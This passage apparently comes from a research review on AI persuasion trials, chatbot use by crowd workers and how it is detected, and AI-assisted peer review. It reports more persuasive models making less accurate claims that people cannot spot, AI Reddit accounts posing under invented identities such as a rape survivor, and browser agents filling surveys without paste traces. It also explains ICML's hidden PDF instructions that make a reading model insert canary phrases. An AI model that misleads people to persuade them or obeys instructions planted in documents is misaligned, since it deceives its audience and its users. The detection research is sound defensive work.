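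Among eight persuasive strategies, prompting the model to provide information worked best. Prompts for moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their experiences) did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. From these results, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that models might outdo elite human persuaders, a few months before they began to test this. They caution that emotional strategies may work badly only when a model uses them, perhaps because people find it less empathetic.

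### Why the estimates for personalization differ

The 2025 study tested personalization in three ways. The researchers put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the prompt, trained models on conversations accompanied by this data and nine demographic and political details, or gave the same data to the reward model. When pooled, these methods added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 points achieved without personal data. No single method added more than one point.

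In the EPFL trial, personal data raised GPT-4's odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, which looks like a far larger effect. Putting the two on the same scale takes a conversion. If opinions follow a logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, an odds ratio of 1.487 corresponds to

$$d = \frac{\ln 1.487}{\pi/\sqrt{3}} \approx \frac{0.397}{1.814} \approx 0.22$$

standard deviations. Suppose that people who start with the same opinion end up with ratings that have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 100-point scale. (The 20 is only an illustration.) The EPFL estimate then amounts to about 4.4 points, ten times the later one. But the same conversion turns the EPFL interval into a range from −0.3 to +9.1 points, and 0.43 lies inside it. The two results are therefore compatible, and chance alone could account for the gap.

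Chance is a plausible explanation because each GPT-4 condition at EPFL had only 150 debates. Given the width of the corrected interval, personalization would have had to raise the odds by about 53% in the sample to reach significance. If the true effect is small, a trial of this size can find a significant effect only when it overestimates the effect's size.

There are also real differences between the experiments:

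- GPT-4 had a sentence or two per stage in which to make its case, so picking the right point for the reader may have mattered a great deal. In the British study, a model could offer many points, and participants revealed their views as they talked, whether or not the model had a profile of them.
- EPFL's participants had to argue for an assigned side in a timed debate. British participants simply discussed a topic with a model that tried to persuade them.
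- The widely quoted EPFL figure of 81.2% uses uninformed humans as its comparison group, while the 0.43 points compare models with and without personal data.

The kind of data doesn't obviously explain the gap. GPT-4 had six demographic facts, while the later models had people's own reasons for their opinions, which should be more useful.

On present evidence, personalization helps a little. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter across a large population. Their estimate also doesn't cover every form of personalization. Nobody in these trials faced a chatbot that had talked to them every day for a year, which would have much more information about them than a survey can collect.

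### Persuasion and accuracy

For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the persuading models. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

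The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when its prompt asked for information and 78% of the time with other prompts. This newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 points less accurate. Using the reward model on open models lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive settings combined had an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

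Inaccurate claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a mild test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. In the wider data, inaccurate claims also added no persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy more likely arises because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones. It isn't inevitable, since training open models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without a significant change in persuasiveness.

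In the 2026 trials, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This matters for feedback training, where a judge's approval is supposed to reflect the quality of an answer. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so accuracy depended more on the model and its developer than on how vigilant the audience was.

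### Can a model tell which argument will convince?

Trials with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and developers often release new models. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues at EPFL (2024) tried a quicker way to assess models' persuasive ability. They reasoned that a model that can recognize a convincing argument and predict whom it will appeal to has some of the skills needed to persuade.

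The researchers used old debates from debate.org, where voters had recorded who argued better and which side they agreed with before and after reading. Voters could choose either side or a tie, so random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. For the first task, they compared the models' answers with the majority vote on 833 political debates. For the other two, they gave models a voter's demographic traits and asked for that voter's position. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk answered the same questions about 751 votes.

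| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B | Humans | Models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who argued better? | 60.5% | 24.9–42.7% | 60.7% (individual voters) | 61.9% |
| Which side did the voter take before the debate? | 42.8% | 41.4–41.7% | 39.3% (crowd workers) | 45.9% |
| Which side did the voter take after the debate? | 44.4% | 39.0–42.3% | 39.9% (crowd workers) | 46.9% |

Rescala and colleagues concluded that models perform on a par with humans. Only GPT-4 did so at judging arguments, but all four models did at predicting individuals' opinions, mainly because the humans did poorly. A conventional statistical model trained on voters' traits and their stances on other issues reached 55% or 58% for opinions before the debate (the paper gives both figures), so the profiles contained information that neither the crowd workers nor the language models used well. Some of the workers'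 answers may also have come from chatbots, since the researchers recruited them on the platform where the lab had found heavy chatbot use, although they did read the workers' written justifications.

The last task is also a poor test of whether a model can predict whom an argument will convince. Many voters finish a debate with the opinion they started with, and a model can get those cases right without understanding the arguments. A better test would include only voters who changed their opinion.

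These were models from 2023, and the 2025 reward model has since provided more direct evidence that a model can learn to recognize convincing text. It predicted changes of opinion well enough that choosing replies by its scores made open models about a third more persuasive. But it needed the results of tens of thousands of real conversations, so it still depended on the kind of human experiments that Rescala and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

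### How much remains months later

Two follow-ups measured how much persuasion fades, which the GPT-4 trial couldn't do. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policy proposals five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

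At the follow-up, the models were still 1.5 points ahead, so their advantage was more than a momentary reaction to a large amount of text. But about six-sevenths of their effect had disappeared. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance. In most cases it covered only one conversation per topic, so it doesn't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

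The same group tested whether persuasion extends to behaviour. In their fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and Claude by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on donations.

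### Persuasion outside paid studies

In late 2024 and early 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tried to study persuasion where it happens naturally, using AI-run accounts to post comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The team didn't ask the users for consent, and some accounts used invented identities, including one of a rape survivor. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish.

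Their draft claimed that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human comments did. This figure is weak evidence because it was never peer reviewed and it compares the AI accounts with whichever other users happened to post, rather than with randomly assigned human opponents. Some of those users may also have been bots. The experiment also deceived people about a stranger's trauma, so its results cannot separate the force of an argument from the sympathy that the invented story attracted.

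Trials with consent avoid that wrong, but they pay for attention that persuaders usually have to win. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet stayed for seven on average, which suggests they found the conversations engaging. But they had already set time aside for a paid survey, and no news feed, friend or rival campaign was competing for it. The study doesn't show how many people would spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with an unfamiliar chatbot on an ordinary evening, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that differences in how many people a message reaches tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

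Payment also affects who takes part. The models kept their lead in most of the demographic and political groups the researchers examined, but everyone in those groups was willing to discuss politics with a stranger online. People who would refuse are missing from the data, and they may be harder to persuade.

The human persuaders were strangers as well. People often take advice from a friend, doctor or colleague they have reason to trust, and none of these trials compared a model with such a person. Nor did any test a chatbot that someone has relied on for months and consults by choice, without being paid. Such a chatbot's influence could be larger or smaller than that of the models tested.

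## Estimating how many crowd workers use chatbots

The persuasion trials relied on Prolific workers to write their own messages and report their own opinions. In the summer of 2023, West's group estimated that about a third of crowd workers were using a chatbot on a task well suited to chatbots. Later estimates for surveys with written answers range from under 10% of participants on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. No good estimate exists yet for tasks that workers complete by clicking.

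### 46 summaries from Mechanical Turk

Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers on Mechanical Turk submitted 48 summaries of medical abstracts to Veselovsky and colleagues, for a dollar each. Removing duplicates left 46. Summarizing a dense abstract is slow for a person but takes a chatbot seconds, so workers who used chatbots would probably use them here. The lab also had summaries of the same 16 abstracts from its 2019 telephone experiment. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so the researchers could safely treat those summaries as human and compare the new ones with them.

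The researchers trained a detector for this one task because general-purpose detectors did badly. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's detector identified only 26% of model-written texts.

1. As human examples, they took 128 good summaries from 2019 and the 16 abstracts themselves.
2. As machine examples, they had ChatGPT summarize each abstract 20 times, which gave 320 texts. Their prompt was the instruction that workers saw, because keystroke logs showed that workers often copied it.
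3. They fine-tuned e5-base, a small pretrained language model, to tell the two kinds of text apart.
4. They tested it on examples they had held back from training.

In the easier test, the researchers trained the classifier on other summaries of the same abstracts, and it was right 99% of the time. In the harder one, they kept four of the 16 abstracts out of the training data, and it was still right 97% of the time. It had apparently learned something about how ChatGPT summarizes, not just the content of particular papers.

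The classifier gives each new summary a probability of being model-written, so the estimate depends on the threshold for labelling a summary that way. With a threshold of 50%, it labelled 21 of the 46 summaries as model-written, or 46% (95% interval 31% to 61%). With a threshold of 98%, it labelled 15, or 33% (20% to 45%). The often-quoted "33–46%" therefore reflects the choice of threshold, not the margin of error, which is much wider in a sample this small. Almost every worker wrote only one summary, so these percentages can also serve as estimates of the share of workers who used a model.

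The task page also recorded typing and pasting. The classifier never saw these records, so the researchers could use them to check its labels. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and at the stricter threshold the classifier labelled all five as human. The other 41 involved pasting, which alone is weak evidence of chatbot use because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract and rearranged them. The researchers looked for the longest passage that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries, that passage was less than a tenth as long as the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of these as model-written. Pasted text that doesn't come from the abstract most likely comes from a chatbot, although a worker could also have written it in another program.

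Both checks suggest that the detector works, but five summaries are too few to rule out a high false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 45% of human texts would still classify all five as human-written about one time in twenty.

### Prolific and the correction for errors

On 3 July 2023 the group repeated the measurement on Prolific, this time with two co-authors from Prolific and one from Microsoft Research. The published version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports 161 workers and the preprint reports 168, but the estimates in the two versions are identical. They seem to come from the larger sample, because the first estimate, 33.3%, is 56 out of 168, and no whole number out of 161 gives that percentage.

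The researchers trained a new classifier on 724 human summaries from 2019 and 1,440 summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On held-out texts, more than 99% of its flags were correct, and it found over 96.5% of the model-written texts. They then estimated prevalence in three ways:

- Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3% (interval 25.9% to 40.1%).
- Averaging the probabilities gave 35.2% (29.8% to 40.6%). Here a summary with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the count. This works only if about 60% of such summaries really are model-written, so the researchers first rescaled the probabilities to match the classifier's accuracy.
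- Counting and then correcting for the classifier's errors gave 35.4% (27.8% to 43.0%).

The correction follows from how flags arise. A detector flags some model-written texts correctly (the fraction it catches is its true-positive rate) and some human texts wrongly (its false-positive rate). The observed share of flagged texts is the sum of the two groups:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true share} \times \text{true-positive rate} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

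Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of model-written texts and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 340 of 1,000 summaries, the true share of model-written summaries is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%.

The three estimates agree closely, but they all depend on the same classifier, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was right. GPTZero gave a somewhat lower estimate of 28.5%. The pasting records are more informative, because the classifier flagged 55% of the summaries in which workers had pasted text and only 9% of those in which they hadn't.

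The classifier flagged 9% of the summaries from workers who didn't paste. The researchers' correction raised their estimate, so they must have assumed that the classifier missed more summaries than it wrongly flagged. But if none of the workers who didn't paste had used a chatbot, the false-positive rate on summaries from 2023 was 9%, and the formula (with a true-positive rate of 96.5%) lowers the prevalence to about 28%. Some of those workers may have retyped a chatbot's answer, in which case the false-positive rate was lower. The "around 30%" in the preprint's abstract is a better summary than any of the three decimals.

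### Good estimates and unsafe accusations

In the invented example, a model wrote 270 of the 340 flagged summaries and people wrote the other 70. The formula subtracts these 70 from the total but doesn't identify them. A requester who refuses to pay for any of the 340 would wrongly deny payment to 70 honest workers, about one in five of those accused.

The problem gets worse when chatbot use is rare. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 summaries are model-written. The same detector catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 human ones. The formula corrects the observed 14% to 5%, the true share, but about two thirds of the flagged workers wrote their own summaries.

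Prolific now offers requesters its own detector. The company says that the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.6% and that 98.7% of its flags on written answers are correct. The second figure depends on how many of the texts in the company's tests were model-written. If 5% of the answers in a survey are model-written and the detector catches every one, a false-positive rate of 0.6% still means that about one in ten flagged answers came from an honest participant.

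The formula also works only if the error rates hold for the texts being classified. In the example with 5% chatbot use, a researcher who thought the false-positive rate was 5% instead of 10% would estimate a prevalence of 10.6%, about twice the true figure. The EPFL group took its error rates from texts that ChatGPT wrote to the researchers' own prompts and from human summaries that were four years old. Workers who used another company's model, asked for a casual tone or edited the result would have been harder to detect, which would make the estimates too low. People may also have started to write more like chatbots, which would make them too high. The classifier also can't distinguish a worker who pasted in a finished summary from one who had a chatbot polish a draft. The researchers didn't know for certain what any individual worker had done, so they couldn't measure the classifier's errors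 on the summaries they were counting.

The finding is still plausible, since the pasting records support it on both platforms. But it covers only one task in the summer of 2023, and the researchers chose that task partly because chatbots do it well.

### Written survey answers since 2023

Most later studies look at open-ended survey questions, which participants answer in a sentence or a short paragraph. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked OpenAI models whether answers were AI-generated. They used the same models on four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT, and three from 2023 and 2024. This is a good way to measure false positives on real answers, because anything flagged in the 2021 surveys is almost certainly a mistake.

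The study reports the later flagged shares without correcting them. The formula needs a true-positive rate, which the researchers couldn't measure, but assuming a rate of 100% gives a minimum for the true share, shown in the last column of the table.

| Detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Minimum true share in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
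| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |

Without the correction, using GPT-4 or GPT-4o would make most answers appear model-written, but both also flag about 40% of answers written before ChatGPT. The minimums are also rough, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-positive rate ranged from 1% to 14% across the four old surveys, and their average may not fit a new survey on another subject.

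Asking people directly gives a similar figure. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed participants from a popular research platform, and 34% reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions. This is the share of people who say they do this, which isn't the same as the share of model-written answers in any one survey. People also under-report their use. In the EPFL group's follow-up experiment on Prolific, only 11 of the 31 workers whose timing or pasted text showed they had used a chatbot admitted it.

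Studies that recorded typing found much less chatbot use on Prolific in 2025. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers three studies with 928 participants, run between May and July. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted text that they couldn't have typed on the page, despite measures to deter them. Simulations suggested that undetected cheating at this level could force researchers to recruit up to 30% more people to find the same effect.

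In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected participants of using AI if they both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, if they pasted as often as there were open-ended questions, or if they said they had used AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, which is compatible with anything from about 2% to 19%. All four denied using AI.

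The Prolific estimates of a third in 2023 and under a tenth in 2025 can't be read as a decline, because the tasks and detection methods differed. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious, while most people can say in a few words whether they'd mind a drone filming them. Counting pastes misses someone who photographs the screen and pastes in only one answer, which the EPFL classifier could have caught from its style. The difference between platforms is more reliable, because Xu and Malkin used the same survey, screening and detection rules on both.

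Even so, the 83.7% figure may not reflect how ordinary people on Mechanical Turk behave. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did, which suggests that some worked together or ran several accounts. Besides paste events, participants' answers also support the suspicion that some used chatbots. Across the study, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users said they would like to have dinner with a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the 153 other participants.

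Pasting alone is a poor measure of chatbot use. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that up to 45% of pilot participants copied or pasted text on an open-ended question, but this is only an upper limit on chatbot use. In Xu and Malkin's data, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once, and many of them showed no other sign of using a chatbot.

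Researchers who buy such data often rely on even weaker signs. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 155, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed chatbot use, most often because of an AI-like style or suspiciously fast work. Speed may be a bad clue. Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took a median of ten minutes, against six for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

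Survey answers are harder to classify than summaries because they are short. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors built for long texts are poorly suited to short answers, and that a participant's behaviour across all the answers can reveal AI use that a single answer doesn't.

### Respondents that run by themselves

All the estimates so far concern people who get help from chatbots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes whole surveys by itself and passes the usual quality checks. This shows that full automation is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing one survey from a link is far easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform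 that tracks its members for months. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and both co-wrote the EPFL group's Prolific study.

Two attempts to count such programs disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Automated respondents made up 11–16% of the Mechanical Turk samples and at most 1% of those from every other platform. Most of the detected cases gave poor, inconsistent answers, which suggests old-fashioned scripts more than language models. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Lead author Andrew Gordon of Prolific told Retraction Watch for *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that, in a pilot, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. Zero errors in 124 is compatible with a false-positive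 rate of about 2%, so the study can't distinguish 1% from none. In the same article, Westwood makes the more serious complaint that outsiders can't test the detector because Prolific hasn't given them access.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* instead reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed, and subtracting these false positives hardly changes the range. But people probably pay more attention in front of a researcher than at home, and if careless humans also fail the tests, the true shares of AI respondents could be much lower. Both studies did find that platforms differ greatly and that some have few automated respondents.

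Counting pastes may not work for these programs either. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial browser agents (chatbots that can operate a web page) attempt their surveys 270 times. Gemini's agent refused every time. Perplexity's pasted its answers, which Xu and Malkin's rules would catch, while Claude's entered text without triggering paste or keyboard events. Asking about AI use worked better, since the agents reported it in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. However, someone could instruct an agent to lie, which Xu and Malkin didn't test.

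### Tasks without writing

Chatbot use is much harder to study in multiple-choice questions, ratings and choices between two model outputs. A worker can show the question to a chatbot, read its answer and click, which leaves no text for a classifier to examine and no pasted answer to detect. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reviews the evidence and puts reported chatbot use at close to one third, but only for crowd work that involves a lot of writing.

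In the published version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the EPFL group predicted that chatbot use would spread to multiple-choice questions and image tasks, if it hadn't already. They argued that models were learning to handle images, workers had always looked for ways to earn faster, and many knew how to automate their work. The article doesn't measure chatbot use on these tasks.

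Xu and Malkin's survey offers weak evidence in the other direction. One multiple-choice question tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. Current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Many suspected users may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. They also gave significantly different answers to six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions, which could be explained by either careless clicking or chatbot opinions. Since 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, the differences may also be due more to the platform than to chatbots.

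Behavioural experiments, which record reaction times and choices, have the same problem. Before writing *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, a group of researchers suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. Another researcher showed that those patterns couldn't establish this, and the group accepted the criticism.

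## Chatbot use in peer review and its effect on scores

Peer reviewers submit a written assessment with their score, unlike crowd workers who only click an answer, so researchers can check whether reviews that look AI-written come with different scores. West's group found that these reviews had slightly higher scores, and that borderline papers with such a review were accepted somewhat more often. The group couldn't tell whether the chatbots or the people using them caused these differences.

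Reviewers are researchers in the paper's field, and nobody pays them per review. But they have a reason to save time, because submissions have grown quickly. ICML, a large machine learning conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026.

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied peer review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Machine learning conferences review full papers, as journals do in other fields, and ICLR publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. In 2024 it had 7,404 submissions and 28,028 reviews. Reviewers could give a paper 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above. A senior researcher called an area chair then weighed the reviews and recommended a decision.

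### At least 15.8% of reviews

The researchers used GPTZero, which had missed four of ten ChatGPT summaries in their crowd-work study. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave a probability below 50% that a human had written it. This flagged 4,887 reviews, or 17.4%. GPTZero also flagged about 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, almost certainly by mistake. Subtracting the expected mistakes left 4,428 reviews, or 15.8%.

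This is a minimum, because the researchers didn't correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed, though it assumes that the old error rate still held in 2024. Almost half of all papers (49.4%) had at least one flagged review. The published version, by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), adds open-source detectors and reports the same main figures.

### Two reviews of the same paper

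AI-assisted reviews might give higher scores only because the reviewers who used AI happened to get better papers. To rule this out, the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, using the 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones. For each paper, they subtracted one human score from the AI-assisted score and used another human score as an independent measure of the paper's quality. They did this for every combination of reviews and gave each paper equal weight.

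AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). The gap was 0.45 points (0.13 to 0.78) for papers that the independent reviewer had given the lowest score. When an AI-assisted and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time, slightly above 50%.

### Matched papers

A slightly higher score needn't change a decision, so the researchers also compared acceptance rates between similar papers.

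1. They took a paper with exactly one AI-assisted review. Suppose its human reviewers gave it 5 and 6.
2. They looked for papers with the same number of reviews, all human, whose scores also included a 5 and a 6. The remaining score could be anything.
3. From these, they chose the paper with the most similar abstract and reviews, according to a model that turns texts into vectors.
4. They repeated this for 2,580 papers and compared how often each group got in.

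Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted (*P* = 0.024). The difference was 4.9 points (*P* = 0.024) for borderline papers, which made up about a fifth of the sample and whose matched human scores averaged between 5 and 6. Borderline papers with only human reviews had an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

The borderline result is fragile. Its standard error gives an interval from about 0.5 to 9 points, and it was the only significant result among seven score groups, although one would expect a single review to matter most for borderline papers. The researchers also calculated that the result might lose significance if some unmeasured factor gave one paper in a pair about a 52% chance of getting the AI-assisted review and the other about 48%.

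Matching on the other reviewers' scores controls well for how strong a paper seemed, but the matching on content was loose. Only 19.6% of pairs shared a keyword, compared with 1.0% of random pairs. If chatbot use is more common in subfields with higher acceptance rates, some of that difference in acceptance rates could remain between the matched papers.

The effect on scores also seems too small to explain the whole 4.9 percentage points. For a paper with four reviews, an extra 0.14 points on one of them raises the average by 0.035. Using the relationship between average score and acceptance at ICLR estimated by Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, that increase would raise a 73.6% chance of acceptance by only about 2 percentage points. Part of the 4.9 points may be luck, or the text of AI-assisted reviews may also have influenced area chairs.

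### The model's leniency or the reviewer's

Neither comparison controls for differences between reviewers. People who use chatbots may be busier, less expert or more generous than other reviewers, and might have given the same scores without help. Russo Latona and colleagues also didn't observe how reviewers used the chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the English of a finished review probably keeps their own verdict, while someone who pastes in a paper and copies the reply may adopt the chatbot's.

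Detection errors add to the uncertainty. The researchers estimate that people wrote about one in ten of the flagged reviews, and GPTZero must have missed some reviews that people edited after a chatbot wrote them. Both errors make the two groups more alike, which probably shrinks the measured difference. But if GPTZero mostly catches reviews that people copied with few changes, the result provides little evidence about lighter chatbot use.

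Sharma and colleagues came closer to separating the model's effect on scores from the reviewer's. They first repeated the same-paper comparison on ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, using a detector based on word frequencies. For papers without detected AI text, scores were 0.24 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human ones. The gap was largest for weak papers, at 0.4 to 0.5 points, and disappeared for good ones.

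They then had GPT-4o review a sample of papers by itself. For ICLR 2025 papers without detected AI text, its scores were 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers'. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality. A reward model would learn very little from preference data labeled by such a judge.

A model on its own was far more lenient than people who used one. Reviewers may have started from a chatbot's generous assessment and corrected most of it, which would also explain why the gap is largest for weak papers. But lenient reviewers who used chatbots only for wording could also produce a small gap. The experiment used one model with a fixed prompt, and nobody knows what the actual reviewers asked their chatbots for.

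Area chairs who use a chatbot for their summaries, called metareviews, do not seem to simply adopt its verdict. The detector flagged up to 49% of metareviews at ICLR 2025. Given the same reviewer scores, papers with a flagged metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. When GPT-4o wrote metareviews, it accepted 19.1% of papers, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5% of the same papers. If area chairs had simply copied the model's decisions, flagged metareviews would have been harsher.

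### More use since 2024

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the share of AI-assisted reviews at ICLR almost doubled in a year, to 26.65%. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports results for ICLR 2026 from a detector that Emi's company, Pangram, sells. Kim, Deng and colleagues (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026) ran the same detector on a sample of reviews from ICML 2026, where some reviewers had agreed not to use language models.

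| Conference | Detector | Share of reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | GPTZero | 15.8% after correction |
| ICLR 2025 | Word frequencies | 26.65% |
| ICLR 2026 | Pangram | 21% as fully AI-generated, over half as at least AI-edited |
| ICML 2026, papers under a ban | Pangram | 47.8% |
| ICML 2026, papers with limited use allowed | Pangram | 63.0% |

The detectors count different things. Pangram's figure of over half for ICLR includes reviews that were only lightly edited with AI, while the word-frequency method counts a review only if it attributes more than 15% of the text to a model. The table is therefore evidence that AI use rose, but it can't give a precise growth rate. Emi reports that Pangram mistook none of the ICLR reviews from 2022 for fully AI-generated text, which suggests that the 21% contains few false positives.

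Scores at ICLR 2026 also rose with the amount of AI text, from an average of about 4.1 for human reviews to 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi concludes that reviewers are handing over their judgement to AI, since rewording an opinion shouldn't change the score. That conclusion assumes that reviewers who use AI would otherwise give similar scores to everyone else. The averages also come from different papers, so they are weaker evidence than the same-paper comparisons.

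### Rules and enforcement

Most large computer science conferences either ban language models in reviewing or allow them for limited purposes, such as polishing text. ICLR's organizers require reviewers to disclose any use, hold them responsible for what the model produces, and have announced penalties. According to Emi, having a model write an entire review may violate ICLR's code of ethics.

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. In 2026, it introduced two policies. The conservative policy keeps the ban. The permissive policy lets reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of papers.

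To enforce the ban, the organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The instructions directed any model that read the file to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. If both phrases appeared, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model, and a person then checked the case. The organizers caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected their 497 papers, some of which already had a full set of reviews.

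The crowd-work classifiers could estimate prevalence but weren't safe for accusing individuals. This method is safer for that purpose. The organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000. But the method is worse for estimating prevalence, because it caught only people who uploaded the PDF and copied the output with little change, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

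Estimates of how many reviewers broke the ban differ widely. The hidden phrases caught about 1.5% of reviews. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, which excluded reviewers already caught, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model. That estimate is uncertain because only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey. Pangram flagged almost half of the reviews in its sample of papers under the ban, though some of those flags may come from grammar checkers, which the rules allowed. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of survey respondents also reported at least one forbidden use.

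### A randomized ban

ICML also randomized part of the policy assignment, which addresses the problem that reviewers who use chatbots may differ from those who don't. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, Kim and colleagues moved a random 10% to the ban. Acceptance rates were 27.0% with the ban and 26.5% without it, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6.

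In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, then looked at 940 papers with reviewers from both groups. The two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points (interval −0.067 to +0.071). Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer across the two comparisons. Area chairs rated these reviews slightly better in the comparison of papers but not in the comparison of reviewers, and length accounted for about half of the advantage.

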